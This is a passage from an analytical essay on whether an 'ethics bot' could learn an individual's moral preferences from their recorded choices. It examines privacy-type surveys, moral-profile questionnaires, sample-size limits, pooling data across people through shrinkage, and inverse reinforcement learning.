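The study's scenarios were hypothetical, and only about a tenth of participants were unconcerned, or roughly a dozen per scenario, which is too few to rule out a real difference in any one case. But Woodruff and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which the types failed to predict people's choices, including one on the personal details people actually disclosed online and another on requests from friends and family to know where someone was. A phone receives the second kind of request when its owner's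 sister wants to find her in a storm.

The Etzionis' bot would sort people into types by their password habits and similar behavior, which might work better than Westin's questions. But people change their passwords to keep out thieves, so the habit is poor evidence of what they would want to keep private from a sister.

A person may not put a single value on keeping even one piece of information private. *What Is Privacy Worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2013) reports a field experiment in which people valued their privacy very differently depending on whether they were selling private information or paying to protect information that was otherwise public. A phone's factory settings put its owner in one of these positions. A model of her privacy choices would need to include that starting position as another feature, along with its interactions with the other features.

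### Finer profiles: the Exosoul project

Exosoul, the Italian project behind the questionnaire about the broken queue machine, began with broad profiles and then abandoned them. In *Exosoul* (2022), Alfieri, Inverardi and colleagues analysed questionnaire answers from 317 students at the University of L'Aquila. Seven scales measured idealism, relativism, honesty and humility, conscientiousness, Machiavellianism, narcissism, and belief in external norms such as law and order. A clustering program grouped students with similar scores into two profiles, which the researchers named "virtuous" (210 students) and "opportunist" (107). They also tried four profiles, to match an existing theory of moral outlooks, and called these legalist, sensible, virtuous and opportunist.

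A statistical check put 98% of the students in the correct one of the two profiles. That sounds impressive, but it means only that the seven scores were enough to recover groups which the same seven scores had defined. The useful test was whether the profiles predicted how students said they behaved online. The published test statistics imply that the profiles accounted for these shares of the variation:

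| Self-reported behaviour | Two profiles | Four profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Violating other people's privacy | 7.6% | 7.4% |
| Infringing copyright | 8.7% | 8.3% |
| Being cautious online | 2.0% | 3.5% |

This is an improvement on Westin's types, but still of little use for an individual. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen opportunist would report more privacy violations than a randomly chosen virtuous student about 67% of the time. The students also described their characters and their conduct in the same questionnaire, so people who like to present themselves well would have strengthened the link. Using four profiles instead of two added almost nothing, because legalist, sensible and virtuous students did not differ reliably in how often they violated other people's privacy.

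The 2022 paper called these findings "very promising". In *Ethical Preferences in the Digital World*, Alfieri, Donati and colleagues (2023) wrote that they had dropped the profiles mainly because of their poor predictive power. They had concluded that calling someone idealistic or Machiavellian was "neither necessary nor sufficient" to determine how that person would act in specific circumstances. The project replaced the profiles with its questionnaire about thirteen scenarios and people's reasons.

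A first trial in Italian produced 88 complete questionnaires, which took 26 minutes on average. In some scenarios, almost everyone gave the same answer. For example, 83 of the 88 said they wouldn't alter their university grades online even if they were sure of getting away with it. Some of the reasons didn't distinguish people either. "Personal experiences" averaged above 4 out of 5 both among people who would tell an acquaintance about a damaging lie and among those who wouldn't. Alfieri and colleagues accepted that this rating was not very informative and planned to split it into two, one for the satisfaction of having chosen well and one for how the choice looks to others.

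The trial tested whether the scenarios brought out the intended reasons. It did not test whether people's answers predict what they would do in a new scenario, so there is still no evidence that the new method succeeds where the profiles failed.

In 2024, Donati and colleagues proposed a new way for the project to store the answers. They treat a moral preference as a disposition, philosophers' term for a tendency that shows itself under certain conditions. A fragile glass is disposed to break if someone drops it, and a brave person is disposed to face a challenge when in danger. A single disposition can produce different responses to different triggers. This suits moral preferences well, because a system can record that someone "eats no meat, except at her grandmother's" without giving her an overall score for vegetarianism.

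But someone still has to fill in the responses, and a disposition with a separate response for each trigger is the table of 1,024 cases again. To avoid this, Donati and colleagues use one answer to represent a whole category of scenarios. If a respondent would take ripe fruit from a private park and gives the law little weight in that choice, the method records a disposition to defy the law, even though the same person may be scrupulous about taxes.

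The consistency check could also filter out the answers most useful to the bot, which are those that depart from a person's general rule. Suppose a respondent rates consequences for others at 4 out of 5 but wouldn't help the post-office clerk write out numbers. Donati and colleagues' planned filter would treat her answer as unsound, because someone who gives other people so much weight ought to help. But she may think that a second person handing out numbers would only confuse the queue.

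### Could a moral theory fill in the details?

Some moral theories can be stated briefly but imply verdicts on a vast range of cases. Utilitarianism, for example, holds that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences, so it ranks any two options once the facts are known. If everyone followed such a theory, a bot would need to know only which theory its owner followed, with no separate weights or exceptions.

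Researchers at the University of Cape Town designed a system, Genet, that lets users choose which moral theory a machine should follow. Most people don't know the names of moral theories, so Seakgwa built three prototypes to identify which theory a user holds (*Developing a Tool for Eliciting Users' Moral Theories for Automated Moral Agents*, 2024). The options were utilitarianism, deontology (some acts are wrong whatever their consequences), egoism (people should pursue their own interests) and divine command theory (right and wrong depend on God's commands).

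In one prototype, users rated 34 statements from psychological scales. Another presented 31 short scenarios about values such as care and loyalty. In the third, users read thought experiments and chose which of four principles they would apply to each.

The scenario prototype used a version of the weighted model. From each user's scores for care (C), fairness (F), loyalty (L), authority (A) and sanctity (S), it calculated a "dilemma score" for the willingness to sacrifice one person for the sake of others:

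D = 3.25 − 0.21C − 0.09F + 0.04L − 0.04A − 0.16S

The weights came from an earlier study of other people and were the same for every user. The formula also had no interaction terms, so it could not account for someone whose concern for care depends on who is asking. The threshold separating utilitarians from deontologists was originally 2.70, the earlier study's average dilemma score, but Seakgwa lowered it to 1.58 after finding in testing that it produced implausibly few utilitarians. All nine people who used this prototype scored between 1.26 and 2.16. The prototype classed five of them as utilitarians, but would have classed none that way with the original threshold.

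To check the labels, Seakgwa asked users to judge seven new scenarios and to rate plain descriptions of the four theories. The labels predicted these answers poorly for all three prototypes. For example, the scenario prototype labelled one user a deontologist, but that user then rated the description of divine command theory 5 out of 5 and that of deontology 2.

However, these results are very weak evidence. Only twenty people, mostly computer science students, completed the study, split among the prototypes in groups of three, nine and eight. Seakgwa calculated that groups of this size could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.9 or more. A fairly good tool would therefore have failed the same test, and the finding that no prototype was better than the others is almost no evidence that they were equally good.

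Better evidence comes from the developers of the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, one of the questionnaires Seakgwa used. In a sample of 960 people, they found only low correlations between scores on the scale and answers on other measures of a utilitarian outlook. They concluded that ordinary people don't have one preferred theory that drives their judgements.

Two moral philosophers took part in the Cape Town study, and the prototypes classed both as utilitarians. One described their view as "something like a rule utilitarian who is quite permissive", and the other as a mixture of utilitarianism, virtue ethics and the ethics of care. Seakgwa reasonably counts "utilitarian" as the nearest available label for both. But even for professional moral philosophers, the correct label leaves some verdicts open. A rule utilitarian may keep a promise that a simpler utilitarian would break, and someone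 drawn to the ethics of care may put a friend before two strangers.

### When a coarse preference is enough

Many of the decisions the Etzionis had in mind are small and routine, such as which fuel a car should use. A defender of the ethics bot can fairly say that most of them require only a rough preference, not a full account of the owner's ethics. The choice model shows when a rough preference is enough.

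A bot can predict some verdicts without knowing exactly how much weight a person gives each value. One such case is a choice that involves no sacrifice. If two fuels cost the same and work equally well, but one pollutes less, everyone who values clean air at all prefers the cleaner one, so the bot only needs to know whether the person values it. Another is a choice where the stakes are lopsided. Two neighbours who give different weights to cutting emissions could disagree about a five-minute detour to save a kilogram of carbon dioxide, but both would accept a one-minute delay and refuse a twenty-minute one.

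Between those extremes, a rough profile will lead to mistakes, but often small ones. If the less committed neighbour would willingly give up three minutes and the bot sends him on the five-minute detour, he loses the equivalent of two minutes by his own weights. For a setting that comes up every day, such as the temperature at which the air conditioning starts, the bot can learn the number from the owner's corrections without inferring the value behind it, as a Nest thermostat does.

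The defence fails when an exception applies that the profile leaves out. How serious an error is then doesn't depend on how precisely the bot has estimated its weights. A bot that refuses the grandmother's chicken on Flora's behalf has made a serious mistake, even though the refusal would be scored as a clear success under its model. Decisions that affect particular people are the most vulnerable to such errors, because what someone owes a sister, a guest or an employee depends on details of the relationship that a general profile omits.

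The scope of a preference also matters, and a coarse preference can still guide a bot if it is narrow. "Never share my location with advertisers" is a crude rule, but a phone can apply it because it covers one kind of information and one kind of recipient. "Privacy pragmatist" is just as crude but covers every kind of information and recipient, which is why Westin's types predicted even simple choices about sharing so badly. A bot could safely use a few dozen narrow rules if it had some way to learn each one. It would need to learn rules about disclosure before acting, because its owner can't take back information the bot has already shared.

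## How many informative choices one person supplies, and what other people's data can add

An ethics bot that followed a few dozen narrow rules would still have to learn each one from its owner's choices, and some kinds of choice rarely come up. The Etzionis noted this about car crashes. By their figures, even a very long record can contain little information about such choices.

### Several lifetimes of driving

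Some researchers suggested that a driverless car could observe human drivers to learn whom to spare in an unavoidable crash. Etzioni and Etzioni objected that such crashes are too rare for a car to learn from. They cited American government data for 2013, when there were 77 injuries and 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven.

At the average rates of one injury per 1.3 million miles and one death per 92 million, a car owner who drives 13,000 miles a year would see about one injury in 100 years and one death in 7,000. Ten injuries would take about 1,000 years, so the Etzionis' "several lifetimes" is if anything an understatement. In many of those crashes the driver would have acted on reflex or had no alternative. The Etzionis add that every crash is different (a kitten causes one and a school bus another), so even ten of them might be a poor guide to the eleventh.

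The Etzionis limited the bot to everyday choices, so it doesn't need a thousand years of data. Whether it would have enough data depends on how often each choice comes up and how many examples the bot needs.

### How many examples are enough

Suppose a driver buys the cleaner of two fuels half the time, and a bot tries to estimate that share from *n* separate purchases. The usual 95% margin of error is approximately

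1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*).

After 10 purchases the margin of error is 31 percentage points, so if she bought the cleaner fuel five times out of ten, her true rate could plausibly be from 19% to 81%. After 100 purchases the margin is 10 points, and after 1,000 it is 3. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes four times as much data.

A bot needs fewer choices to detect a strong preference than to detect a weak one in someone whose values favor both options. A driver who didn't care which fuel she bought would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of choosing the cleaner one ten times in a row, so ten such choices would be fairly strong evidence that something was making the driver choose it.

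If we take 100 examples as a reasonable target, we can estimate how long a bot would need to collect them. The yearly rates below are illustrative guesses, except the last, which follows from the crash figures.

| Choice | Times a year | Years to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Which fuel to buy | 40 | 2.5 |
| Whether to eat what a host has cooked | 12 | 8 |
| Whether to give to a charity that asks | 6 | 17 |
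| Whether to pick up a hitchhiker | 1 | 100 |
| What to do in a crash that injures someone | 0.01 | 10,000 |

The exemption for everyday choices works well for fuel. It works badly for charity, since a person's views may change in 17 years, and it doesn't work at all for hitchhikers, even though they are one of the Etzionis' own examples.

### Why a long log can contain few choices

Even the count in the fuel row is optimistic, because it treats every visit to a petrol station as a choice between fuels. If the station on the driver's way to work sells only one kind, her forty visits a year provide no evidence of how she ranks the two fuels.

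The weighted choice model makes this precise. The information that one choice is expected to provide about the weight a person gives to some feature is

*p*(1 − *p*) × *d*²,

where *p* is the probability that she picks a given option and *d* is how much the two options differ on that feature. If they don't differ at all, *d* is zero and so is the information, however many such choices the log contains. The other part of the formula penalises foregone conclusions. An evenly balanced choice has a *p*(1 − *p*) of 0.25, while a choice that she would make 99% of the time has one of about 0.01. With the same difference between the options, it takes roughly 25 of these near-certain choices to reveal as much about her weight as one that could have gone either way.

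Most everyday choices are nearly certain in advance. People buy the same bread and drive the same route, and companies design their products so that customers seldom have to stop and think. A bot that only observes must wait for balanced dilemmas to arise, whereas an experimenter can present many of them in one session.

Repetition inflates the count further. Imagine that a woman's shopping record shows 100 purchases of recycled paper. If she set up a standing order once, the record contains one decision and 99 deliveries. In less extreme cases, survey statisticians estimate how many independent observations a set of related ones is worth with the formula

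*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ),

where ρ (rho) is the correlation between them. For a bot, the correlation that does the damage comes from causes unrelated to the woman's values, such as always using the same shop. With ρ at 0.1, her 100 purchases are worth about nine independent ones. With ρ at 0.5 they are worth about two, and no number of further purchases from the same shop would take the total above two.

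The Etzionis' "many thousands of items of information" might therefore contain a few dozen informative choices about the environment and two or three about privacy. Nobody seems to have counted these choices for a real person, and doing so would require judging each entry in the log separately.

### Learning several weights at once

So far the bot has had to estimate only one number. A profile with ten features and an exception for every pair of features has 55 numbers, and the bot must estimate all of them from the same choices.

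Data on exceptions is especially scarce because an exception matters only when two features occur together. Suppose meat is offered at one dinner in ten, and one dinner in ten is cooked by someone who would be hurt by a refusal. If the two are unrelated, they coincide at one dinner in a hundred. A record of 1,000 dinners, covering nearly three years, would be excellent evidence about what Flora eats at home, but it would include only about ten cases like the chicken at her grandmother's. The margin of error on ten cases is 31 percentage points.

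Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, tested how the number of features affects learning. They simulated 20 voters with known weights, had each one answer a series of comparisons with some randomness, and estimated the weights from the answers. They then checked how often the estimated weights picked the same winner from five options, in a vote of the whole group, as the true weights did:

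| Comparisons per voter | 10 features | 20 features |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 84.3% | 74.6% |
| 100 | 92.4% | 88.2% |

With twice as many features, 100 comparisons gave only a slightly better result than 30 had before. These figures also overstate how well a bot serving one person would do, because they measure accuracy on a group's decision, in which one voter's errors partly cancel another's. When Noothigattu and colleagues used 40 voters instead of 20, accuracy with ten features and 30 comparisons per voter rose to 89.3%, although they had no more data on any single voter. The simulated voters were also unusually easy to learn because, apart from random noise, they always followed the weighted formula.

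A choice between real options is also hard to interpret because they differ in many ways at once. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. We assume that she liked the small classes and the liberal arts, not that she chose Brown because it comes earlier in the alphabet. A standard preference model lacks this common sense and gives every difference between the options some credit for the choice. The owner of a Prius likewise chose low emissions, low fuel bills, a quiet engine and a certain reputation in one purchase. More data helps only if these features sometimes vary separately. If organic food always costs more in the shops a man uses, ten years of receipts will show whether he buys it at the higher price, but won't separate his concern for farming methods from his indifference to price.

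Wojtowicz and colleagues try to supply the missing common sense with a language model. The model reads pairs of moral dilemmas, writes out reasons for choosing each side, and condenses them into ten named dimensions, one of which runs from "public" to "private". The program that learns a person's preferences then has to estimate ten numbers instead of the 4,096 in its raw description of each option. In an experiment with 450 people, this improved predictions of moral choices the program had not seen. Predictions improved again when participants could correct what the program had inferred from each choice.

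This is probably the right approach for a bot with little data, but the comparison was lenient. The ten dimensions beat randomly chosen directions, which shows that they capture something people care about, but not how they compare with a good list written by hand. They also covered only about 14% to 17% of the variation in how the options differed. Most of the rest is presumably irrelevant to anybody's morals, but if a person's decisions depend on something in the discarded part, the program can't learn it from any number of her choices. The corrections also require an owner who is willing to review the bot's inferences, which is the sort of work the Etzionis wanted to spare people.

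### What twenty answers can do

The clearest direct test of learning from a few moral choices concerns kidney transplants. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) used data from 132 people who had each made 40 decisions about which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in age, how much they drank and how many dependents they had. For each person, the researchers fitted a small decision tree and a small neural network to 20 of the decisions and predicted the other 20. The decision tree got 76.6% right and the neural network 82.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. When people could also choose to flip a coin, which gave the models three possible answers, the figures were 71.1% and 76.1%.

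So twenty answers can be enough to learn something useful, provided that the choice has only three attributes and every answer bears on them. The participants gave nearly seven answers for each attribute, and the dilemmas were designed to vary the attributes.

Large language models given the same 20 decisions as examples got only 51% to 64% of the others right. The examples did not consistently help. With them, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 58% to 64%, while GPT-4o fell from 61% to 57%. Newer models may well make better use of examples. The simple models' results show that the 20 decisions contained usable information.

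It is less clear how much of the 82% reflects knowledge of the individual. In a related set of 14 kidney dilemmas, people chose the less popular patient 17% of the time, so a program that always predicted the majority's choice would have been right 83% of the time without knowing who was answering. Nine of those dilemmas varied only one attribute, which made them easier to predict, so the 83% can't be compared directly with the 82%. A fairer comparison is with models that Dickerson and colleagues fitted to everyone's decisions together. On each person's last ten decisions, the tree was right 77.6% of the time and the network 76.6%. Personal data thus seems to have improved the network's accuracy by about six percentage points and the tree's not at all, though the test decisions were not quite the same.

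Longer questionnaires can do better still. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a later project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes surplus food. Donors, recipients, volunteers and staff compared organisations that might receive a donation, and many of them answered as many as 100 questions. The resulting models predicted about 90% of a person's comparisons. The participants knew the subject and thought hard about their answers, and the models had to predict only one kind of decision. If an ethics bot needed roughly 100 good answers for each of several dozen kinds of decision, it would need several thousand in all, and would have to find them among choices that nobody designed to be informative.

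### Borrowing from other people

Most people will never supply that much, so a practical bot would have to pool data from many people. The best-known moral dataset, Moral Machine, shows both the appeal and the difficulties of pooling. It comes from a website where visitors decide what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do, such as whether to hit three elderly pedestrians crossing against the light or swerve and kill a child and two adults inside the car. Each session has 13 of these dilemmas.

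Noothigattu and colleagues used 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 visitors, an average of 14 each. That is enough data to estimate the crowd's preferences precisely, but not any one visitor's. For a choice that divides people evenly, the margin of error for the whole crowd is less than a tenth of a percentage point, even if we count each visitor only once. For one visitor's 14 answers, it is 26 percentage points.

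The model also described each outcome by 23 features, such as the number of pregnant women or dogs, so the average visitor gave fewer answers than there were weights to estimate. Infinitely many different sets of weights can then usually fit all 14 answers perfectly, whatever the answers are, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the weights are right. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 comparisons may be too few for accurate individual models. They also note that some visitors may have answered carelessly, but expect much of this noise to cancel out when the votes are combined. That is reasonable for their purpose of finding out what society as a whole would choose. But an ethics bot models only one person, so there are no other people's votes to cancel out her careless answers.

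*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) uses other people's data to improve the model of each individual. Its model has two levels. At the lower level, each person has their own weights on 18 features, such as being young, being a doctor or crossing on a red light. At the upper level, the model assumes that the weights of people in the same group follow a bell-shaped distribution around a group average. It estimates both levels together. For a newcomer, the model starts from the group average, uses the spread to estimate how far she is likely to differ from it, and moves its estimate towards her own weights with each answer she gives.

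The upper level also records which weights tend to go together. Kim and colleagues suggest that a culture that puts a high value on infants will probably put a high value on pregnant women too. If someone's answers show concern for infants, the model can raise its estimate of the weight she gives pregnancy before she has judged any case involving it. This would be very useful for an ethics bot, because a pooled model could measure how closely purchases and driving are related in people who have left informative records of both, and then apply that relationship to someone who has left only purchases. The Etzionis simply assumed that the two express the same values.

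To test the model, Kim and colleagues drew groups of 4 to 128 people from 10,000 Moral Machine visitors. They trained the model on each person's first eight answers and used it to predict the other five. They compared it with three simpler models. Two of these gave everyone the same weights, one on individual characters and the other on the 18 features. The third gave each person separate weights but learned them only from that person's eight answers.

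The two-level model's predictions kept improving as the group grew. The third model's did not, because it estimates each person's weights without using anyone else's data. Kim and colleagues think the two-level model did better than the shared weights because it allows for individual differences, and better than the separate weights because it uses the group's data. They treated each random sample of visitors as one group, without sorting people by country or outlook, so pooling evidently helps even when the members of a group have little in common beyond having visited the same website.

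It is less clear how much other people's data helps predict a person's distinctive views. According to *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), a choice model predicted Moral Machine judgments with 77.1% accuracy, nearly as good as a neural network, once it included features of the dilemma such as whether the choice was between humans and animals or between old and young people. Most people save the humans, so a model can predict many of these judgments without any information about the person making them. The predictions that matter for an ethics bot are those for people who disagree with the majority.

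Kim and colleagues also looked for a way to learn more from each answer. Using 22,451 judgments from 1,727 Americans, they found that people took longer over dilemmas the model was less certain about. They suggest that a quick decision indicates a large difference in value between the options, and that a future model could learn faster by using decision times. A bot could also time its owner's decisions, though someone who takes a long time to choose a washing machine may only be comparing prices.

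They trained and tested their model on the same kind of dilemma, and left transferring moral principles from one domain to another for a future experiment. Their results don't show that a person's decisions about runaway cars would help predict her views on fuel, charity or privacy.

### How much weight the group should get

A simpler version of the two-level model shows how it balances a person's own data against the group's. Suppose a bot wants to know how many minutes of delay a driver would accept to save a kilogram of carbon dioxide, and that each informative choice gives it a rough reading of the answer. The best estimate is a weighted average of the driver's own readings and the group's average, and the weight on the driver's own data is

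*n*τ² / (*n*τ² + σ²).

Here *n* is the number of readings and τ² (tau squared) is the variance between people, or how much they really differ. σ² (sigma squared) is the variance between one person's readings, which reflects moods, distractions and anything else that makes her choices erratic. Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls each individual estimate towards the group.

Suppose τ² is 1 and σ² is 4, so people typically differ from the group average by about one minute and a single reading is typically off by about two minutes. With four readings, the weight on the driver's own data is 4/(4 + 4), or 50%. With 36 readings, it is 36/(36 + 4), or 90%. If the group's average is five minutes and the driver's four readings average seven, the bot's estimate is six minutes. If her average is still seven after 36 readings, the estimate rises to 6.8 minutes.

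The gain from pooling can be large. With four readings, the bot's average squared error is 1 if it uses only the driver's own data, and also 1 if it ignores her data and uses the group's average. Combining the two lowers the error to 0.5. The bot would need eight readings to do equally well from her data alone.

The formula gives the group more weight when people hardly differ, because τ² is then small and the group is a good guide to everybody. The more people differ, the sooner the bot should rely mainly on the individual's own choices. When the owner has never faced a certain kind of choice, *n* is zero and the bot applies the group's average. If she has met one hitchhiker, the bot would give 20% of the weight to her own conduct and 80% to everyone else's. For rare choices, a pooled ethics bot would therefore largely follow the community's values, which the Etzionis had hoped to avoid.

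### What pooling costs unusual people

Shrinkage reduces the average error across a group but increases the error for some people. In the example with four readings, a driver whose true figure is exactly the group's average of five minutes has an expected squared error of 0.25 with shrinkage and 1 without it. For a driver whose true figure is eight minutes, shrinkage raises the expected squared error from 1 to 2.5. It raises the error for anyone whose true figure is more than about 1.7 minutes from the group's average. If people's true figures follow a bell curve, about one in twelve people are that far from the average and would be better off with a bot that learned only from them.

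Pooling also biases the bot's errors toward other people's views. A pooled bot will tend to make an unusually committed environmentalist's car less green than she wants and an unusually indifferent driver's car greener than he wants, whereas a bot that learned only from its owner would err in both directions. More data from the owner reduces this bias, and after 36 readings it is slight. But it is strongest for the people with the least data, who have no easy way to tell that their devices are acting on other people's values.

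The bot's error for an unusual person also depends on which group the designer chose. Kim and colleagues mention countries, cultures and regions as possible groups. A vegetarian in a cattle-farming town will get a different starting point if the bot pools her with her neighbours than if it pools her with people across the country who buy similar food. The second grouping seems better for predicting her meals and may be worse for predicting how she treats her neighbours. A designer could compare the groupings by their accuracy, but this would favour the one that suited most users, even if another suited unusual users better.

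Bell curves also describe opinion poorly when people fall into distinct camps. If nine people out of ten eat meat without reluctance and the tenth never eats it, the average person is mildly reluctant to eat meat, which describes nobody in the group. A bot that started from this average would still suggest meat to a new vegetarian owner, only less often. For group decisions, Noothigattu and colleagues suggest replacing the single average voter with a mixture of several types. A personal bot could similarly start with a handful of types and use its owner's choices to work out which one she belongs to. This would suit a sharp division such as vegetarianism, where a few meals would be enough to identify the owner's type. For privacy preferences, the bot would need better types than Westin's three.

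### New users and new cases

Designers of recommendation software, to which the Etzionis compared their bot, call the shortage of personal data the cold-start problem. A film service has no data on a new subscriber's taste, so it typically begins with popular films, asks her to name a few favourites, or uses any data it has on similar customers. As she watches more films, it relies more on her own history. This is shrinkage in practice, and it works well enough to support large businesses.

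An ethics bot's mistakes are harder to correct than a film service's. If the service recommends a bad film, the subscriber loses ten minutes before turning it off, and the service can use that response to improve its recommendations. The owner of an ethics bot may never notice that her car passed a stranded motorist while she was reading in the back, so the bot would receive no correction.

Film services also have the advantage that thousands of people watch the same film, so a service can see who liked it and doesn't need to know what makes it good. They struggle with a new film that nobody has rated, and almost every moral case is like that. Nobody else has decided whether to eat this chicken, cooked by this grandmother, after last month's argument about vegetarianism. To learn from other people's dinners, the bot must describe the case in general terms, such as meat, a relative and hurt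 feelings, and its prediction can be no more specific than that description. Pooling therefore helps far more with the quantity problem than with the granularity problem, because data from millions of users could give precise weights to the features on the designer's list but couldn't add a missing one.

Data pooled from enough drivers would include many crashes, even though each driver has few. At the rates Etzioni and Etzioni cite, a million drivers who each cover 13,000 miles in a year would produce about 10,000 injuries and 140 deaths. Etzioni and Etzioni considered pooling and objected that cars which learned from millions of drivers would pick up speeding, tailgating and road rage, because observation teaches a machine "what is common" and not what is ethical. Limiting the bot to choices that the law leaves open removes the worst of these habits, but the objection still applies to the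 choices that remain. If most drivers pass stranded motorists because they are late for work, a bot trained on pooled data will start by assuming that its owner thinks driving on is right.

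## Whether recorded conduct shows what a person believes is right

A driver who always passes stranded motorists may think that driving on is right, or she may think it is wrong and do it anyway. A complete record of her driving could let a bot predict accurately that she will pass the next one, but it would not show which of these she believes. The bot needs some further reason to treat her conduct as evidence of her moral beliefs.

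### The case for conduct over self-report

The Etzionis preferred records to interviews because people misdescribe themselves. For example, a man may say he attends church but play golf during services, since he can claim to attend without giving up his golf.

The classic evidence of a gap between attitudes and behaviour comes from the sociologist Richard LaPiere, who toured the United States with a Chinese couple in the early 1930s. Only one of the roughly 250 hotels and restaurants they visited turned them away. When LaPiere later wrote to ask the same businesses whether they would accept Chinese guests, more than 90% of those that replied said no.

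It is harder to say whether the conduct was a better guide to anyone's moral views. A clerk who believed in excluding Chinese guests may still have accepted a polite couple because refusing them in person would have been embarrassing. The clerk also may not have been the person who answered the letter.

Some of the gap between people's stated attitudes and their conduct arises because researchers ask questions that are too general. In 1979 the psychologists Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard compared women's attitudes with whether they used the contraceptive pill over the next two years. Attitudes to birth control in general correlated at only 0.08 with use of the pill, while attitudes to using the pill during those two years correlated at 0.57. This is another example of the granularity problem, and it is more a reason to avoid vague questions than to stop asking people about their attitudes.

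These studies all test whether words predict deeds, but the Etzionis' ethics bot depends on deeds revealing moral beliefs. The golfer may not care about church, or he may feel guilty on the course every Sunday. His exaggeration about attending church is weak evidence of guilt, since he would have little reason to exaggerate unless he, or someone he wanted to impress, thought church mattered. A bot that planned his Sundays from his records would book him a tee time, and he might think that was the wrong choice.

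### Other explanations for the same record

If Flora gives in to the roast beef, she acts against her own judgement about what is best, which philosophers call weakness of will. Suppose she orders beef at 40 of 100 lunches. She might think eating beef is wrong and give in 40% of the time, or she might see nothing wrong with it and want it 40% of the time. The record fits both explanations equally well, and recording more lunches wouldn't show which is right.

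Flora may also have a consistent tendency that she rejects. O'Neill and colleagues imagine that she has more sympathy for cows than for chickens but regards this as a bias. Her orders would then consistently spare cows, and a bot that applied this pattern to her shopping would automate a bias she was trying to correct.

Much of a person's record reflects circumstances rather than beliefs. A man may buy eggs from caged hens because he can't afford the others, or because he has bought the same kind for twenty years. If he shares a supermarket account with his wife and teenage son, some of the purchases in his profile are theirs.

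Default settings are a particular problem for the Etzionis, who argued against menus of options partly because most people never change the defaults. They cite Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein's 2003 comparison of organ donation policies, which found that about 12% of people were donors in Germany, where they had to opt in, and more than 99% in Austria, where they had to opt out. These figures don't show that almost all Austrians and hardly any Germans believe in donating organs. Similarly, five years of location sharing on a person's phone may reflect only the manufacturer's choice of default.

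Etzioni and Etzioni themselves note that people's decisions depend on their emotions and interpretations of reality as well as their values. They use this point to predict that driverless cars will do better than human drivers on many of these factors. But a bot that learns from human decisions has to separate people's values from the fear, haste and misunderstanding that also affected those decisions.

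### What a refused premium shows

The weighted choice model makes it possible to work out exactly how much one purchase reveals. Suppose a shopper gives a weight of *a* to a product being green and a weight of *b* to each dollar she spends. The green version of a detergent costs $2 more. She buys it if *a* is greater than 2*b*, so if she refuses, and we ignore random error, we learn that

*a*/*b* < 2.

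Greenness is worth less than two dollars to her. That could be because *a* is small and she doesn't care much about the environment, or because *b* is large and she has little money to spare.

Data on more purchases would give a more precise estimate of the ratio *a*/*b*, but wouldn't reveal *a* and *b* separately. Suppose Ana cares a great deal about the environment (*a* = 6) but has hardly any money left after paying her rent (*b* = 4), while Ben cares little about the environment (*a* = 0.6) and is well off (*b* = 0.4). Both would pay a premium of up to $1.50, so apart from random error they would make the same choice at every price.

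The ratio is enough for a bot to buy detergent, but it is inadequate when the person must give up something other than money or when their circumstances change. Suppose that Ana and Ben both give a weight of 0.5 to a minute of their time, and that sorting the rubbish produces the same environmental benefit as the detergent. Ana would spend up to 12 minutes sorting, and Ben would spend just over one. If Ana gets a better job and *b* falls to 1, she will pay up to $6 for green detergent, but a bot that had learned only from her receipts would keep refusing to buy it for her.

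When someone rejects a greener option that is also cheaper, a tight budget can't be the reason. The Etzionis mention that Nest once set its thermostats up to two degrees away from what households preferred, in the direction that was better for the environment, and that many people rejected the setting. It would have saved them money, but they may have wanted to be comfortable or objected to a company adjusting their heating.

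### Inferring goals from behaviour

Computer scientists have a general method for this kind of inference, called inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and trains a program to collect as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

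*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares the method with a similar one that economists developed separately. In a common version, the program guesses the rewards, calculates how someone pursuing them would act, taking into account each action's later consequences, and compares the result with the person's record. It adjusts the rewards and repeats the process until the two match as closely as possible. The program predicts probabilities with the same kind of logistic formula as the choice model, except that each option's score includes what is likely to happen afterwards.

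The method can work well. Google Maps applied it to 110 million trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and Rawat and Rust report that its recommendations improved overall route quality by 16% to 24%. An ethics bot should likewise infer its owner's underlying goals, not just her habits, because goals can guide it in situations she has never faced.

However, many reward functions can produce the same behaviour. Suppose that a driver stops for one stranded motorist in ten on her way to work. The table gives two explanations, with all rewards measured relative to driving on:

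| | She wants to help but fears being late | She dislikes stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for stopping | +0.8 | −2.2 |
| Later cost of being late for work | −3.0 | 0 |
| Total on a workday | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| Chance of stopping on a workday | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of stopping on a free Sunday | 69% | 10% |

Both fit her commuting record perfectly but make very different predictions about Sundays. Rawat and Rust show that this problem is general. A program can always fit the record by counting the value of later consequences as part of the immediate reward, as the right-hand column does, and the fit stays perfect until those consequences change.

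Observing the driver on Sundays would help. According to Rawat and Rust, Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that observing a person in two sufficiently different environments is enough to identify their rewards, up to a constant. Economists often make an assumption instead, for example that doing nothing has a reward of zero. Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumption is wrong, the estimated rewards will be wrong even though the model fits perfectly. An ethics bot couldn't safely assume that driving on is neutral for its owner, because part of its task is to find out whether she feels guilty about it.

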